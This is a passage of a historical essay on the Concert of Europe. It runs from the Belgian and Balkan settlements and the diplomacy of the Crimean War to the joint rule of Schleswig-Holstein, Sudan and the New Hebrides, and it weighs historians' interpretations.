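The terms became less favourable to Belgium in October 1831 because William had used force. His army invaded in August, routed the Belgians within days, and withdrew only when a French army marched to their rescue. The French foreign minister then asked Leopold for territory in return. Leopold refused, and Britain was prepared to force the French out if they stayed. But the campaign had shown that Belgium could not defend itself, and the eastern powers rallied to William. Van Eenoo concludes in *Birth of a Nation* (2009) that the conference then resolved the outstanding issues in the Netherlands' favour.

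Leopold complained that he had taken the throne on the basis of the Eighteen Articles, and he considered abdicating. Instead, his envoy accepted the new terms, yielding, as he wrote in a note, to "the imperious law of necessity".

William still refused, and his troops held the citadel of Antwerp. Austria's chancellor, Metternich, suggested financial sanctions. Tsar Nicholas I rejected any measure that would hurt William, and in October 1832 he withdrew his representatives from the conference. Britain and France then acted without the other three. Their navies blockaded the Dutch coast while a French army besieged the citadel, which surrendered in December. The French went home afterwards, as they had promised.

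William still refused to sign the Twenty-Four Articles after losing Antwerp. An armistice in 1833 opened the river Scheldt to Belgian trade and left Belgium holding the disputed parts of Limburg and Luxembourg, and Belgium paid nothing towards the debt. His refusal was now helping the Belgians, and in March 1838 he announced that he would accept the Articles.

Leopold argued that terms from seven years earlier no longer applied. The powers reduced the debt but would not move the border. On 19 March 1839 the Belgian parliament voted 58 to 42 to accept the terms, and both countries signed in April.

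Both sides had therefore gained by resisting. William improved his terms by invading, and Belgium reduced its debt by waiting. Resistance worked because the five powers disagreed about how much force to use and against whom. Neither side could reopen a point on which all five agreed, such as the border after 1831. The bargain fits Slantchev's view that the Vienna system could absorb territorial changes that left the powers' basic incentives alone, since a neutral Belgium kept France out much as the larger kingdom was meant to.

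### The Congress of Berlin and the Montenegrin border

By 1878 the powers were more willing to seek gains for themselves. Russia had just defeated the Ottoman Empire and, in the Treaty of San Stefano in March, had created a large Bulgaria that reached the Aegean Sea. Britain and Austria-Hungary expected Bulgaria to be a Russian satellite and insisted on a congress, which met in Berlin from 13 June to 13 July under the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Italy, Russia and the Ottoman Empire had votes, but Britain and Russia had already agreed on the main points of the Bulgarian settlement in May.

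The Balkan states had no vote. Greek delegates put their case to the congress on 29 June and Romanian delegates on 1 July, and both had to leave the room afterwards. Serbia and Montenegro sent envoys who lobbied outside the sessions. The Bulgarians had no delegation at the congress, which also ignored petitions from Albanians who did not want their districts given to neighbouring states.

The congress divided the Bulgaria of San Stefano into three main parts. The land north of the Balkan Mountains became a self-governing principality that paid tribute to the sultan. South of the mountains the powers created Eastern Rumelia, an Ottoman province with a Christian governor and some autonomy. They returned Macedonia to direct Ottoman rule.

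Romania had fought on Russia's side, and Russia had promised in 1877 to respect its territory. But Russia then demanded southern Bessarabia, which it had lost in 1856, and the congress agreed. In exchange, Romania received northern Dobruja, on the Black Sea coast. The powers also said they would recognize Romania's independence only if it gave equal rights to people of all religions, a condition that mainly affected Jews. Greece did better, because the congress recommended a new border with the Ottoman Empire, and after three years of pressure Greece obtained most of Thessaly.

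The congress also gave Austria-Hungary the right to occupy and administer Bosnia and Herzegovina, which remained legally Ottoman. Austro-Hungarian leaders expected little trouble, but when their troops crossed the border on 29 July, local Muslims, joined by some Orthodox Serbs, fought them with weapons from Ottoman depots. Sarajevo fell on 19 August after street fighting, but the campaign lasted until October. Austria-Hungary had to send well over 150,000 soldiers and suffered more than 5,000 casualties.

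The Treaty of Berlin contained no clause barring the powers from taking territory for themselves. Besides southern Bessarabia, Russia kept the towns of Kars and Batum in the Caucasus, and Britain had already obtained Cyprus from the sultan in a secret agreement. The Concert still stopped one power from taking everything, but it now did so partly by compensating the others with territory.

The congress awarded Montenegro the districts of Plav and Gusinje, but their mostly Albanian inhabitants soon took up arms to keep the Montenegrins out. The powers then proposed different land, and Albanians there resisted as well. The powers finally settled on the port of Ulcinj, then called Dulcigno, which the sultan was reluctant to give up.

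Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, lists naval demonstrations among the Concert's usual means of bringing smaller powers into line. In September 1880 warships from all six European great powers assembled off the Adriatic coast under a British admiral to press the Ottoman sultan to hand Ulcinj to Montenegro. The six governments signed a new promise to seek no territory or exclusive advantage, but several were unwilling to open fire, and the sultan did not yield. Britain then proposed seizing the customs house at Smyrna, one of his main sources of revenue. Only Russia and Italy supported the plan. The sultan apparently did not know how divided the powers were, and he gave in that October. In November his own troops defeated the Albanian fighters resisting the transfer and handed over the town.

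### Were small states safer?

Paul Schroeder makes the strongest claim for the Concert's treatment of small states. In a passage Lascurettes quotes, he writes that at no time before 1815–1848 or since could a small European state "feel so confident" that no great power would conquer or annex it. Lascurettes adds that no European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859, by violence or otherwise. By contrast, Poland, Venice, Genoa and most of the small German states had disappeared between 1772 and 1815.

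The finding depends on what counts as a state. Prussia took over the two small Hohenzollern principalities in southern Germany in 1850, and Tuscany absorbed the duchy of Lucca in 1847. Their rulers had agreed, and the Vienna settlement had provided for Lucca's transfer. The Free City of Cracow is a harder case. It had about 150,000 people, and one widely used list of states, from the Correlates of War project, leaves out any with fewer than half a million before 1920.

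The Congress of Vienna had made Cracow a free and neutral city in 1815 under the protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia, which could not agree on who should get it. It was the last part of Poland with its own government. In February 1846 Polish nationalists there launched an uprising that lasted less than two weeks. The three protectors then agreed to abolish the republic, and Austria annexed it in November. They argued that because they had created the republic, they could dissolve it. But its status was part of the Final Act of Vienna, which Britain and France had also signed, and the three powers had consulted neither.

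Britain and France only protested, and did so separately because they were quarrelling over royal marriages in Spain. Palmerston had warned that if the Vienna treaty did not hold on the Vistula, it might not hold on the Rhine or the Po either.

In 1815 the powers made most of the Duchy of Warsaw, Napoleon's Polish client state, into a kingdom ruled by the Russian tsar, with its own constitution. Tsar Nicholas I abolished the constitution after crushing the revolt of 1830–31, and the other powers let him. Müller, who generally admires the Concert, concedes that it ignored and suppressed a people's wishes when they conflicted with its members' interests, citing Poland as his example.

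A state that kept its borders could still lose control of its government. In 1821, a few months after the three eastern powers claimed a right to act against revolutions, an Austrian army overthrew the constitutional government of Naples. Naples survived as a state, so the invasion does not appear in a count of state deaths.

The count also makes the Concert look better than it was, because it begins only after the victors had chosen which states to restore, and the states that remained in 1815 were largely the ones they wanted to keep. Lascurettes cites Andreas Osiander's argument that the powers favoured traditional monarchies, which helped to save Saxony and worked against the republics of Genoa and Venice.

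Schroeder is still probably right about conquest, at least for states that the powers recognised and found useful. Prussia's dispute with Switzerland over Neuchâtel in 1856–57 is some evidence for this. Prussia's king had inherited a claim to Neuchâtel, which wanted to belong wholly to Switzerland, and French and British mediators persuaded him to give it up in return for largely symbolic concessions. But small states had no right to safety that they could invoke, and they were safest when the great powers around them disagreed about who should have them. Belgium survived because Britain would not let France have it, and Prussia and Austria agreed with Britain. In Cracow, all the neighbours wanted the same thing, and the powers that objected were far away.

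The settlements themselves lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Decision | How long it held |
|---|---|
| Greek independence, 1830 | It still holds |
| Greece's northern border, 1832 | Until 1881, when Greece gained most of Thessaly |
| Border between Belgium and the Netherlands, 1839 | It holds today with small changes |
| Belgian neutrality, 1839 | Until Germany invaded in August 1914 |
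| Division of Bulgaria, 1878 | Until 1885, when Eastern Rumelia joined the principality |
| Russian rule in southern Bessarabia, 1878 | Until 1918, when Romania recovered it |
| Austro-Hungarian occupation of Bosnia, 1878 | Until 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed it |
| Transfer of Ulcinj to Montenegro, 1880 | The town is still Montenegrin |

Belgium gave up land and the right to choose its own alliances, and in return it was not invaded for 75 years. Van Eenoo notes that an international tribunal still relied on the 1839 treaty in 2005, in a case about a disused railway across Dutch territory. Greece became independent with a foreign king and a debt it could not service, and it removed the king before it cleared the debt.

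The division of Bulgaria ended soonest because it depended on the cooperation of people who did not want it. In September 1885 Bulgarian officers in Eastern Rumelia arrested the governor and proclaimed union with the principality. The powers held a conference in Constantinople but could not agree to send troops. In 1886 they accepted a formula under which the sultan appointed the prince of Bulgaria as governor of Eastern Rumelia. Romania was just as unhappy about losing southern Bessarabia, but a Russian army held the territory, and Romania took forty years to regain it.

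## The Crimean War and the end of the Concert of Europe

In the summer of 1853 all five great powers accepted a formula for ending a quarrel between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans, who had no representative at the talks, would not sign it without changes. By the following spring Britain and France were fighting Russia in the first war between great powers since 1815.

### The Holy Places and the Menshikov mission

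Catholic and Orthodox clergy had long competed for control of the Christian shrines in Jerusalem and Bethlehem, which were under Ottoman rule. France supported the Catholics and Russia the Orthodox. After French threats, the sultan gave the Catholics new privileges, and in February 1853 Tsar Nicholas I sent Prince Alexander Menshikov to Constantinople to demand the same for the Orthodox.

Menshikov also wanted a convention confirming Russia as protector of the Orthodox religion throughout the Ottoman Empire. According to *How to entrap your protector* (Onea, 2024), this would have covered about 12 million people, a third of the sultan's subjects. The Ottomans made concessions over the shrines, which could have ended the original dispute, but refused the convention. Menshikov broke off talks in May, and in early July Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman principalities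 in what is now Romania, to force the sultan to give in.

Britain mainly wanted to keep Russia from controlling the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. In the 1830s Lord Palmerston had publicly committed Britain to the "integrity and independence" of the Ottoman Empire, a much broader promise than the government meant to keep. Lord Aberdeen, prime minister in 1853, thought the formula absurd. His government did not consider the occupation of the principalities a reason for war. It sent a squadron to the entrance of the Dardanelles and advised the Ottomans to wait for mediation.

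### The Vienna Note

The Austrian foreign minister, Count Buol, drew up a settlement in Vienna with the ambassadors of Britain, France and Prussia. It was a note for the sultan to send to Tsar Nicholas, who accepted it. Onea's supplementary *Appendix I* describes it as a take-it-or-leave-it arrangement among the great powers. When someone warned the British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, that the Ottomans might refuse, he replied, "oh, we are to decide for them, you know."

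The Ottoman foreign minister, Reshid Pasha, accepted the Note in August on condition that the powers change three passages. The changes looked small, but they determined whether Russia would have a say in how the sultan treated his Orthodox subjects.

| Subject | Vienna Note | Ottoman amendment | Russian objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church privileges | The tsars have always cared for the Orthodox Church's privileges in the Ottoman Empire, and the sultans have never refused to confirm them | The tsars care for the Orthodox faith; the sultans themselves have always watched over its privileges in their empire | Russia wants recognition of its concern for Orthodox believers in Turkey |
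| Earlier treaties with Russia, chiefly that of 1774 | The sultan will respect their terms on "the protection of the Christian religion" | The protection is "by the Porte", meaning the Ottoman government | The change weakens the treaty of 1774 while appearing to confirm it |
| Equal treatment | The Orthodox will share in advantages given to other Christians | They will share only in those given to other Ottoman subjects | The sultan could deny them what he grants to foreign clergy, such as the Latin patriarch of Jerusalem |

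The Spectator, a London weekly, called the Ottoman reasons for the changes "perfectly sensible" on 10 September. By then Russia had refused the changes. The Russian foreign minister, Karl Nesselrode, argued that the tsar had accepted the Note without altering a word and could not allow the sultan a right to change it that the tsar had given up. He added that Russia was entitled to refuse important changes and that the Ottomans had no reason to insist on trivial ones. Russia still offered to leave the principalities once the sultan signed the original text, as The Spectator reported a week later.

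Nesselrode also wrote a commentary on the three changes, and it leaked to the press. It confirmed that Russia read the Note much as Reshid had feared, and British newspapers attacked the government for supporting the Note. Clarendon had been ready to insist that the Ottomans sign, but he now conceded that "we cannot press the Turks too hard about the Note", because the public would not accept it.

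Nicholas tried to repair the damage when he met Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria at Olmütz in late September. He said he wanted no new rights over the sultan's subjects, and Buol proposed that the powers recommend the original Note again with this assurance attached. Napoleon III of France was inclined to agree. The British cabinet no longer trusted Russian assurances and refused, and France followed. This was probably the five powers' last good chance to agree, though the Ottomans had already decided to fight and might have refused again.

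### Sinope and the declarations of war

The Ottoman Empire declared war on 4 October and soon began fighting on the Danube. The British fleet moved to Constantinople with orders to defend Ottoman territory against direct attack, and its admiral told his Russian counterpart about these orders.

In November the Ottomans sent a flotilla into the Black Sea to supply their army in the Caucasus. The British advised against the voyage, then persuaded the Ottomans to keep their largest warships at home to avoid provoking Russia. On 30 November a Russian squadron found the flotilla at anchor in the Ottoman port of Sinope and destroyed all but one of its ships. According to Onea, 4,000 of the 4,200 Ottoman sailors died.

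Russia and the Ottomans were already at war, so the attack did not break the rules of war. But it took place in a harbour that Britain had said it would protect, and the British press called it a massacre. In January 1854 the British and French fleets entered the Black Sea. The two governments then demanded that Russia leave the principalities, received no answer, and declared war in the last week of March.

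Onea argues that the Ottomans deliberately drew Britain into the war, which he calls entrapment. Records of the Ottoman Grand Council show that Reshid's faction expected to lose to Russia alone, and that Reshid spoke of luring in the great powers to "take them to war". According to Onea, the Ottomans repeatedly appeared conciliatory and then escalated, as when they accepted the Note but added unacceptable amendments. Each time, Britain had to support them or face public anger for abandoning them. Aberdeen complained at the time that the Turks had drawn Britain in "step by step".

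The council records are good evidence that the Ottomans wanted British help and knew they might not get it. Onea's suggestion that they also set up the flotilla at Sinope to be destroyed has less support, because the British had asked for its strongest ships to stay behind. Reshid also had a plain reason to refuse the Note, which he compared to drinking poison. The four powers had assumed that the Ottomans, a third party, would accept terms affecting their independence, and when the Ottomans refused, the powers could not agree to force them.

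### The peace of 1856 and the Black Sea clauses

In the summer of 1854, Austria threatened to enter the war, and Russia withdrew from the principalities. This removed the immediate cause of the war, but Britain and France also wanted to reduce Russian power in the Black Sea. They invaded Crimea that September to destroy the naval base at Sevastopol. At a conference in Vienna in 1855, Austria suggested limiting Russia's Black Sea fleet to its pre-war size. The chief British and French negotiators recommended accepting this, but their governments refused. Sevastopol fell that September, and Russia accepted the allies' terms in January 1856 after another Austrian threat. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers had died, most from disease.

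The Treaty of Paris of 30 March 1856 gave the Ottoman Empire a place in Europe's public law and a promise by the powers to respect its independence and territory, both of which it had lacked in 1815. Russia gave up southern Bessarabia and its special rights in the principalities.

The Black Sea clauses were harsher. They closed the sea to all warships, apart from a few light vessels for policing the coast, and barred Russia and the Ottomans from keeping naval arsenals on its shores. Although the same terms bound both powers, the sultan could keep a fleet in the straits or the Mediterranean and send it into the Black Sea if war came. Russia had no such option, so it could not properly defend its southern coast. The victors of 1815 had occupied France for three years, but they had not forbidden it to keep a navy off its own shores.

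The Black Sea clauses of the 1856 Treaty of Paris lasted fourteen years. On 31 October 1870, while France was losing a war with Prussia, the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by them. Britain protested but would have had to fight without France to enforce them. The powers met in London in January 1871 and signed a declaration that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. In March they gave Russia that consent, which preserved the rule even though Russia had already renounced the clauses on its own.

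### Why the Concert broke down

Jervis's account of how concerts form also implies that they end because the fears left by a great war fade with time, which weakens the incentives to cooperate.

Aberdeen, Palmerston and Nesselrode all remembered the Napoleonic Wars, which counts against the explanation that the Concert broke down because memories of those wars had faded, although the gap of nearly forty years fits it well. Aberdeen had seen the aftermath of the battle of Leipzig in 1813. Palmerston, the cabinet's leading advocate of confronting Russia, had been secretary at war from 1809 until 1828, and Nesselrode had served the tsar at the Congress of Vienna. The three men drew different conclusions about Russia and the Ottomans. Memories may have faded more among newspaper readers, but that would make public opinion the cause.

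Lascurettes counts public opinion among the causes of the Concert's collapse, along with the inexperience of the leaders who replaced Metternich's generation after 1848. He argues that these leaders found it harder to justify concessions to unpopular foreign governments, and that each breach of the rules made the next one easier. Clarendon's retreat over the Vienna Note strongly supports the claim about public opinion. The claim about new leaders fits Napoleon III and Franz Joseph but not Nicholas, who had ruled Russia since 1825 with Nesselrode as his foreign minister throughout. Russia started the crisis, although its government was the one least changed by 1848 and least answerable to its public.

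Schroeder (1972), in *Austria, Great Britain, and the Crimean War*, puts most of the blame on the West. He thinks the Concert depended on the rule "Thou shalt not challenge or seek to humiliate another great power", and that Britain and France broke it. In his view, Russia was looking for a way to retreat without disgrace, and the West refused to provide one. The refusal after Olmütz and the Black Sea clauses both support his argument.

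Elrod (1976), in *The Concert of Europe: A Fresh Look at an International System*, finds the same disregard for the rule in the treatment of Austria. Britain and France invited Count Cavour, the prime minister of Piedmont-Sardinia, to the peace congress of 1856, although Piedmont wanted Austria's Italian provinces. Elrod calls this an open insult. He adds that Palmerston enjoyed inflicting what he called "salutary moral humiliation" on other great powers.

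Russia had sent Menshikov and occupied the principalities before the West did anything to humiliate it. Müller even treats the war as an example of the Concert working, since two members opposed a third that had abandoned restraint. The Concert had also survived the humiliation of France in 1840, when the other four powers made an agreement about Egypt without it. They brought France back the next year by including it in a new convention on the straits. The powers also readmitted Russia to the conference table in 1856, but on terms that gave it a lasting reason to overturn the settlement.

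Slantchev argues that the territorial bargain of 1815 held the Concert together. If so, losing the credible threats behind that bargain could be fatal. He offers this as an alternative to accounts that blame nationalism and liberalism. But the 1815 map was still largely intact in 1853, and the war began over lands it did not cover. *A Priceless Grace?* (2021) finds that the Ottomans first proposed bringing their disputes with Russia into the negotiations at the Congress of Vienna, then rejected the idea themselves. The historian Ozan Ozavcı, quoted in History Today's review of *The Invention of the Eastern Question*, says the Ottomans saw European legal frameworks as "biased instruments that favoured powerful nations".

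Slantchev's argument fits the years after the war better. Russia now cared more about escaping the Black Sea clauses than about preserving Austria's position, and in 1859 it secretly promised to stay neutral if France fought Austria in Italy. Austria lost that war and gave up most of Lombardy. Russia stayed neutral again when Prussia fought Austria in 1866.

The oldest of the explanations is that the powers split over revolutions. In 1820 army revolts forced the kings of Spain and Naples to accept constitutions. At a congress in Troppau, now Opava in the Czech Republic, Austria, Prussia and Russia responded by declaring that states that had undergone threatening revolutions "ipso facto cease to be members of the European Alliance", and that the powers would bring them back, by force if necessary. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, accepted that a power might act against a revolution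 that directly endangered it, but he rejected any general right to do so.

The powers never resolved this disagreement. Palmerston later supported liberal movements abroad, and the three eastern monarchies drew closer against them. But Castlereagh had told the other courts that the quarrel need not affect their cooperation on anything else, and after Troppau the powers still settled the affairs of Greece and Belgium. The alignments of 1854 did not follow the ideological divide. Russian troops had helped Austria crush a revolution in Hungary in 1849, yet five years later Austria was threatening Russia with war.

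Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, adds the rise of industrial Britain as a cause. In his theory, an institution's rules reflect the balance of power at its founding, and great powers that have since grown stronger demand new ones. This should make a concert especially fragile, because it includes several great powers and is meant to restrain them as well as small states. In 1853, however, Britain was trying to preserve the existing arrangements in the Near East, while Russia was demanding change.

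Schroeder's explanation seems most useful for the years after 1856, when the peace had turned Russia from a satisfied power into a dissatisfied one. It accounts less well for the outbreak of the war. Russia had overreached, but the powers had dealt with overreaching members before by finding terms that let them retreat. This time the terms also needed the consent of the Ottomans, who refused, and British opinion made it very hard for London to force them.

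### When the Concert ended

Those who date the Concert's end to 1822 can point to Castlereagh's suicide that August. His successor, George Canning, welcomed a return to "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" (quoted in Lascurettes). After the congress at Verona later that year, heads of government and foreign ministers largely stopped meeting in person and left the work to ambassadors. The main exceptions were the peace congresses of 1856 and 1878.

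Lascurettes prefers the years between 1848 and 1856. Elrod's article covers the Concert up to 1854. Müller thinks that all dates before 1914 are mistaken, because the powers kept meeting. He cites the historian Matthias Schulz's finding that their meetings were most numerous between 1849 and 1869. The 26 meetings on Lascurettes's list, which omits many smaller conferences and includes one planned for Vienna in 1839 that fell through, can be divided as follows:

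| Period | Meetings | Meetings per decade | Wars between great powers that began after Waterloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1814–1822 | 6 | 6.7 | None |
| 1823–1848 | 5 | 1.9 | None |
| 1849–1869 | 8 | 3.8 | Crimean War; France and Austria, 1859; Austria and Prussia, 1866 |
| 1870–1913 | 7 | 1.6 | France and Prussia, 1870 |

On this list too, 1849–1869 has the most meetings, though they were more frequent in the first nine years. It also had the most wars between great powers. Müller's explanation is that the members saw the danger and worked harder to prevent or contain war. This is plausible because none of these wars drew in all five powers. But it also means that the number of meetings is a poor measure of how well the Concert was working, since governments confer more when they have more disputes.

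The terms the powers would accept at a meeting are better evidence. In 1831 all five promised to take nothing for themselves from Belgium. In 1866 France, Britain and Russia proposed a conference to prevent war between Austria and Prussia, and Austria agreed to come only if no participant could gain territory or power. The sponsors gave up because they thought only a bargain over territory might work. Elrod doubts that Napoleon III's many calls for congresses were serious, since the changes he wanted, including an independent Poland and the transfer of Venetia from Austria to Italy, would probably have caused the wars that a concert exists to prevent.

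The commitment to settle Europe's borders together therefore seems to have failed between 1854 and 1871. The powers continued to meet, however, and this could still be valuable, as it was after the Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire in October 1912. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, Austria-Hungary was determined to remove them, and Russia supported Serbia. From December, the great powers' ambassadors met in London under the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. They agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia from the sea, and Austria-Hungary and Russia stood down some of the troops they had called up.

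The conference was less successful at enforcing its decisions. It awarded the town of Scutari to Albania, but Montenegro captured it in April 1913 despite an international naval blockade, and left only when Austria-Hungary threatened to act alone. That October, without waiting for the other powers, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum to withdraw from Albanian territory, and Serbia complied. Leaders in Vienna could reasonably conclude that threats worked faster than conferences. Müller suggests that the Concert's record of settling crises may also have made people elsewhere complacent. He thinks an arms race that the powers had never managed to limit did much to destroy their remaining cooperation.

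On 23 July 1914, less than a month after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a much harsher ultimatum. On 26 July, Grey proposed that Britain, France, Germany and Italy hold another ambassadors' conference in London. France and Italy accepted. Russia preferred to talk to Austria-Hungary directly first, but was willing to let the four powers try. Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary during the Balkan crisis, but in early July it had promised to support its ally against Serbia. On 27 July it refused the conference, saying it would amount to a court of arbitration over Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the next day.

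## Territories under joint sovereignty: Schleswig-Holstein, Sudan, the New Hebrides, Samoa and Tangier

While the Concert of Europe was settling other countries' borders, some of its members tried to own or govern land together. Austria and Prussia shared Schleswig and Holstein from 1864, and Britain later took part in the joint rule of Samoa, Sudan, the New Hebrides and Tangier. All five arrangements have ended, but France and Spain still share a small island in the river between them.

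### Condominiums and similar arrangements

Lawyers distinguish a condominium from similar arrangements by the partners' joint sovereignty over the territory. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, traces the idea to the Roman law of undivided property, in which each owner has a share of the whole but no separate plot. A state that enters a condominium must therefore accept that the territory belongs to its partner as much as to itself. Samuels argues that critics often blame condominiums for the failures of other arrangements.

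| Arrangement | Who holds sovereignty | Who governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condominium | The partners, jointly | The partners, or one on behalf of both | Schleswig and Holstein |
| Coimperium | Another state | Several states, as caretakers | Germany after 1945 |
| Protectorate | The protected state | That state, while its protector handles defence and often much else | Most of Morocco under France |
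| Mandate | Nobody for the time being | Usually one state, under the League of Nations | South-West Africa |
| International zone | The original sovereign | Several states, through common bodies | Tangier |

Who holds sovereignty over a jointly governed territory matters most when the arrangement ends. The powers could return Tangier to the sultan of Morocco, who was its sovereign. In a condominium the partners themselves are sovereign, so one of them has to sell, lose or give away its share. Samoa and Tangier were not condominiums in the strict legal sense, because the powers that governed them jointly did not hold sovereignty, but those powers faced the same practical problems.

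The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht doubted that condominiums were of much practical use. In a passage that Samuels quotes, he suggested that only states on good terms could run one, and that such states would find a simpler arrangement. Samuels replies that most condominiums were hasty last resorts and that a carefully planned one could last.

### Schleswig-Holstein, 1864–1866

Until 1864 the king of Denmark was also duke of Schleswig and Holstein, which lie between Denmark and Germany. Austria and Prussia invaded in February of that year, after Denmark adopted a constitution that tied Schleswig more closely to the kingdom. In the Treaty of Vienna of 30 October 1864, the Danish king gave up Schleswig, Holstein and the smaller duchy of Lauenburg to the Austrian emperor and the Prussian king together. Each victor sent a civil commissioner, and the two men ran the duchies jointly.

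Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, hoped to annex the duchies. But Austria, whose nearest territory was hundreds of kilometres away, had little use for them and leaned towards handing them to Duke Frederick of Augustenburg, a German prince with a following among the inhabitants.

After months of quarrels, Austria and Prussia agreed on a looser arrangement in the Convention of Gastein of 14 August 1865. Austria would administer Holstein and Prussia would administer Schleswig, but they kept joint sovereignty over both duchies. Prussia bought out Austria's share of Lauenburg and obtained military roads across Holstein. The Austrian general Ludwig von Gablenz governed Holstein, and the Prussian general Edwin von Manteuffel governed Schleswig. The convention named no court or umpire to settle disputes between the two powers.

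The inhabitants had no vote on any of this, though Gablenz let the duke's supporters organise. In January 1866 they held a mass meeting at Altona and demanded an assembly for the duchies. Bismarck protested that Austria was tolerating an attack on the rights of both sovereigns. On 1 June Austria referred the duchies' future to the German Confederation, the league of German states, and announced that it would summon Holstein's own assembly. Prussia replied that Austria had broken the Gastein convention, so the earlier joint administration was back in force and Prussian troops could enter Holstein. They entered within days. Gablenz, who had far fewer men, withdrew, and the two countries were at war by mid-June.

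In June 1866 Prussia used its share in Holstein as a legal ground for marching in, which counts against Samuels's view that joint sovereignty made it harder for either partner to breach the agreement. Samuels also thinks a shared conservative outlook helped the partners. Austria and Prussia did both distrust popular movements, but this became another source of complaint once one of them found a popular movement useful. Bismarck's larger aim was to push Austria out of German affairs, and the duchies gave him an occasion to do so.

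Austria lost the war in seven weeks and transferred its rights to Prussia in the Treaty of Prague. The treaty also promised northern Schleswig to Denmark if the people there voted for it. Austria and Prussia cancelled the promise in 1878. The vote took place only in 1920, after Germany had lost the First World War, and the northern part chose Denmark.

### Sudan, 1899–1956

Egypt had ruled Sudan for about sixty years when a religious uprising drove it out in the 1880s. British and Egyptian troops under General Herbert Kitchener reconquered the country between 1896 and 1898. Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882, but Britain's claim to Sudan rested on Egypt's, so it chose a condominium over annexation. In August 1898 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his representative in Cairo that Britain expected "a predominant voice in all matters connected with the Sudan" (quoted in Samuels).

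The Anglo-Egyptian agreement of 19 January 1899 gave Britain effective control of Sudan. The British and Egyptian flags were to fly side by side, but a single governor-general held all military and civil power and made laws by proclamation. Egypt's ruler, the khedive, appointed him on Britain's recommendation and could not dismiss him without Britain's consent. Egyptian laws did not apply in Sudan unless the governor-general proclaimed them. The agreement needed no procedure for deadlock because Egypt could not block a decision. Every governor-general was British, and the first three also commanded the Egyptian army.

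Egypt supplied soldiers, junior officials and much of the early money for the condominium in Sudan. In November 1924, Egyptian nationalists shot its governor-general, Sir Lee Stack, in Cairo. Lord Allenby, the British high commissioner in Egypt, demanded a fine of £500,000 and the removal of all Egyptian officers and Egyptian units from Sudan within 24 hours. The Egyptian government refused to withdraw them, so Britain expelled them. Some Sudanese soldiers in Khartoum mutinied in sympathy with the Egyptians, and British troops suppressed the mutiny. The condominium legally survived the expulsion, and both countries' flags continued to fly.

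The Sudanese had almost no formal say in government until the 1940s, when Britain set up an advisory council for the north and then a legislative assembly. Their best opportunity came from the dispute between Britain and Egypt. In 1951 Egypt renounced the 1899 agreement and proclaimed its king ruler of Sudan, but Britain ignored this. The officers who overthrew the king in 1952 dropped the claim and offered the Sudanese self-determination, expecting them to choose union with Egypt. Britain could hardly offer less, and it expected the Sudanese to choose independence.

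Britain and Egypt signed an agreement on these lines in February 1953. For the first time they created bodies that neither controlled. A commission of two Sudanese, a Briton, an Egyptian and a Pakistani chairman supervised the governor-general, and another under an Indian chairman supervised the elections. The party that favoured union with Egypt won, but once in office its leader, Ismail al-Azhari, moved towards full independence, which parliament declared unanimously in December 1955. Britain and Egypt recognised the new state on 1 January 1956.

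Samuels concludes from Sudan that a condominium needs equal partners, and reports that critics blame British rule for the sectarian politics that followed. Yet the unequal arrangement in Sudan lasted 57 years, while the formally equal one between Austria and Prussia lasted less than two. Inequality kept the administration working, but it also left Egypt with a grievance that Sudanese politicians could eventually use.

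### The New Hebrides, 1906–1980

The New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, are a chain of about 80 islands in the south-west Pacific where British and French settlers, traders and missionaries competed in the nineteenth century. In 1887 Britain and France set up a joint naval commission to protect their nationals. Neither country gained possession of the islands, and another power could still have claimed them. In their 1907 instructions to their representatives, the two governments wrote that the new joint government would prevent "the possible appearance of a third Power".

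That government rested on the *Convention between the United Kingdom and France Concerning the New Hebrides* (1906), which made the islands "a region of joint influence". A revised protocol followed in August 1914, but the war delayed it until 1922. Each power had a High Commissioner, who delegated his work to a Resident Commissioner in the islands. British subjects and French citizens remained under their own countries' laws, and other foreigners had six months to choose one of the two systems.

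The two Resident Commissioners could issue regulations for everyone, but only if both agreed. Each commanded one of two police divisions, which had to be equal in strength. Architects in Sydney designed a shared barracks with matching wings, but according to the University of Auckland Library, neither it nor a planned joint prison was ever built, and each power used its own. Posts, public works, ports and public health were joint services. Britain and France split equally any costs that local taxes and fines didn't cover.

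The convention relied mainly on the Joint Court to break ties. The court heard all land disputes and all cases between islanders and settlers. Britain and France each appointed a judge, and the king of Spain appointed the president, who could be neither British nor French. If the two governments disagreed about removing the president, the king decided. Disputes between the two Resident Commissioners had no such umpire.

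The last president of the Joint Court of the New Hebrides left in 1939, and the British and French governments never replaced him. They agreed that the British and French judges would share his powers and that one assessor, a lay member drawn from the leading settlers, would sit and vote in most cases. The two judges heard land cases without an assessor, although settlers and islanders fought over land more than anything else. In *Condominium v. Fred Charley of Emau* (1970), a prosecutor argued that criminal trials had always required five assessors, which would have made the court's composition unlawful for thirty years. The judges rejected this argument, partly because neither power had objected in all that time. When a British MP asked in 1977 whether Spain's king would fill the vacancy, a minister replied that the 1939 arrangement was satisfactory, according to Hansard.

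Islanders had few rights under this system. The convention barred them from becoming subjects or citizens of either power, and there was no New Hebridean state, so most of them had no nationality until 1980, according to *Stateless Persons, Eligible Citizens and Protected Places*. An islander accused of a crime against a settler faced the law of the victim's country, so the same act could bring a British or a French penalty. That country's Resident Commissioner carried out the sentence and could reduce it.

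The rules on land also favoured settlers with older claims. An islander could challenge a recent title deed by arguing that the seller had not understood it. If the settler had registered the deed before 1896, the islander could not use that argument but could still allege fraud or violence.

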